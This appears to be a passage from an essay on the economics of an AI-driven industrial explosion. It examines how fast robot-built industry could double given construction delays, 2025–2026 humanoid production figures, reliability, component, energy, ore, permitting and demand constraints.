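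One of several reasons to doubt that growth would follow this series is that cheaper robots alone would hardly speed it up. Binder estimates that making robots and computers free would shorten the doubling time only from 1.2 to 1.1 years. Steel mills, power stations and machine tools would also have to become cheaper, and whichever improved most slowly would hold back the rest.

Past progress also hasn't made industry better at copying itself. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026) repeats the calculation with American tables going back to 1947 and finds that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since then. Labour was expensive, so engineers replaced workers with machines, and each unit of output now requires more capital.

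According to Binder, robot labour would make some of the old methods worthwhile again. He estimates that industry could double in four to eight months if it used the best methods from several decades, left out offices and other things that only human workers need, and built cheaper machines that wear out sooner. These changes would be a one-time gain, so growth would keep accelerating only if engineers kept finding ways to save capital, which they have had much less reason to look for until now.

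Delays are a more basic problem. Suppose capital becomes useful only after a time T, because somebody has to build and install it. If the growth rate without any delay is r, the actual rate g satisfies the equation:

g = r·exp(−g·T)

The table uses the invented economy from before, without wear and with increasingly productive capital. The last column includes a six-month delay.

| Growth rate without delay | Doubling time without delay | With a six-month delay |
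|---|---|---|
| 71% a year | 1 year | 15 months |
| Twice as high | 6 months | 9 months |
| 10 times as high | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 100 times as high | 3.5 days | 7 weeks |

Making capital a hundred times as productive shortens the doubling time only about ninefold if the delay stays the same. Doubling times would keep shrinking, but output would never become infinite at a finite date, much as in the case Moravec worked out between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Growth would follow the six-year series only if construction sped up along with everything else. Smaller machines like the Autofac's might help, although Carl Feynman commented on Part 3 that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way when they shrink.

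It is also unclear whether learning comes from making things or from the years of research done at the same time. Production usually grew steadily while costs fell, so it is hard to separate the two in the data. If a doubling took only a week, engineers would have little time to see how one generation of machines wears before the next was finished. Kelly's objection to thinkism applies here, since faster thinking wouldn't make the machines wear any sooner.

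### Robots in late 2026

Robots today can do far less than these estimates assume, but companies are making many more of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. The Chinese company AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026, or 43.1 per cent of the market (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). That implies about 22,500 shipped worldwide in those six months, more than the estimated production for all of 2025.

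In October, Tesla began producing its Optimus robot in California. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customers could receive the first ones in 2027. The Chinese carmaker XPENG plans to start mass production of its IRON humanoid robot in January. *XPENG IRON Humanoid Robot Heads to Mass Production in January* (Holden, 2026) reports that the robots will first work in XPENG's own stores.

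Total output can double quickly without growing exponentially. Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, reports that a Chinese company went from 5,000 robots made since it started to 10,000 in two weeks. The robots did not make one another, and at the same pace the next doubling would take four weeks and the one after that eight.

Most humanoids don't yet do useful work. Denain and Rivière think most buyers want them for research or marketing. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, says mass production is running ahead of proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Opinión, reports that Tesla is keeping the robots it has made this year in-house for testing and data collection, and that Elon Musk called reliability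 a central obstacle. The best example of real factory work comes from the same article. Figure's robots spent eleven months at a BMW plant in the United States and helped produce more than 30,000 vehicles.

Reliability matters more as the number of robots grows. A robot that attempts one task a minute around the clock makes 1,440 attempts a day. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, it fails about 14 times a day. At 99.99 per cent, it fails about once a week. Ten million such robots would still fail about 1.4 million times a day, and other robots would have to fix nearly all of those failures.

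*Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, by the consultancy McKinsey, also lists cost, dexterity and safety around people as unsolved problems for humanoid robots. Todd compares the dexterity of today's robots to a toddler's.

Binder argues that the real problem is control, not hardware. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. So a sufficiently intelligent machine probably doesn't need a perfect hand. But an amputee can feel the rest of their body and has a lifetime of practice, so we can't infer from the comparison how much intelligence would be enough.

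Factories install hundreds of thousands of robotic arms every year, and some of those arms already help build other robots. But taking over final assembly wouldn't achieve much by itself. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories producing ten million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 operating staff. If each earned $50,000 a year, their wages would add at most $600 to the cost of a robot. Most of the work is in the rest of the supply chain, including mines, steel mills and component plants, and robots would have to do that work too.

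The scarcest components are reducers, the precise gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the current supply is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers can increase production, because reducers don't require the extreme precision of chips. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became very useful and demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. These figures assume that people run the factories. Altman's first million robots could therefore exist within a few years, if AI makes them worth buying.

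### Chips, energy, ore, permits and demand

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* worried most about chip factories as a bottleneck. One doubted that such a complicated industry, with such long lead times, could double every year however much investors spent. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy can make up for long lead times by building more factories at once. Another reader pointed out that older kinds of chips would be much easier to scale up than the most advanced ones.

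Binder's reply may be right in the long run, but his method is poorly suited to this problem. A single company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and input-output tables, which record dollars, wouldn't show whether it could expand quickly. Binder concedes that he could have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

Energy would slow growth more predictably. Binder calculates that a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and that burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. These figures are for factories running day and night, and they exclude construction delays. The solar figure also includes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees isn't enough.

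Solar panels also limit growth, because a panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all the electricity from solar panels went into making more of them, their number would take about eight months to double. Duckweed shows that solar-powered growth can be faster, but engineers would have to invent much better panels to achieve it.

Poorer ores should slow growth only slightly. The average copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today, so miners have to dig up about four times as much rock for each ton of copper. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, a ton of copper would require about 3.3 times as much mining equipment. But mining is such a small part of the economy that even needing 20 times as much equipment for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower growth only from 79 to 75 per cent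 a year. Aluminium is far more abundant than copper and can replace it in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be bulkier. Gold may be harder to replace in electronics. One reader calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

Permits could delay all of this, and the fastest estimates in Part 3 leave out permitting time. Builders in China can finish a factory in six to nine months, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Binder thinks regulation will slow growth but can't stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and stronger than its rivals. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This is a good argument once one country has shown that the robots produce this kind of growth. Before that,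 governments would have to accept the disruption based on a forecast, and voters might well refuse.

Some tasks might also remain that only people can do, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links". Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other tasks could move to those, and production could still grow twentyfold. After that growth, a little over four doublings, production would stall unless someone had automated the remaining tasks.

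Demand might also run out. One reader of Part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that factories can supply other factories without shoppers, and that an arms race has no natural limit. The first reader accepted that this was possible but didn't think it was a normal extension of today's economy. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Consumer demand could therefore sustain the first three or four doublings of output, if people who lost their jobs to robots could still afford to buy things. After that, growth would depend on new wants, or on governments and companies that build to gain power.
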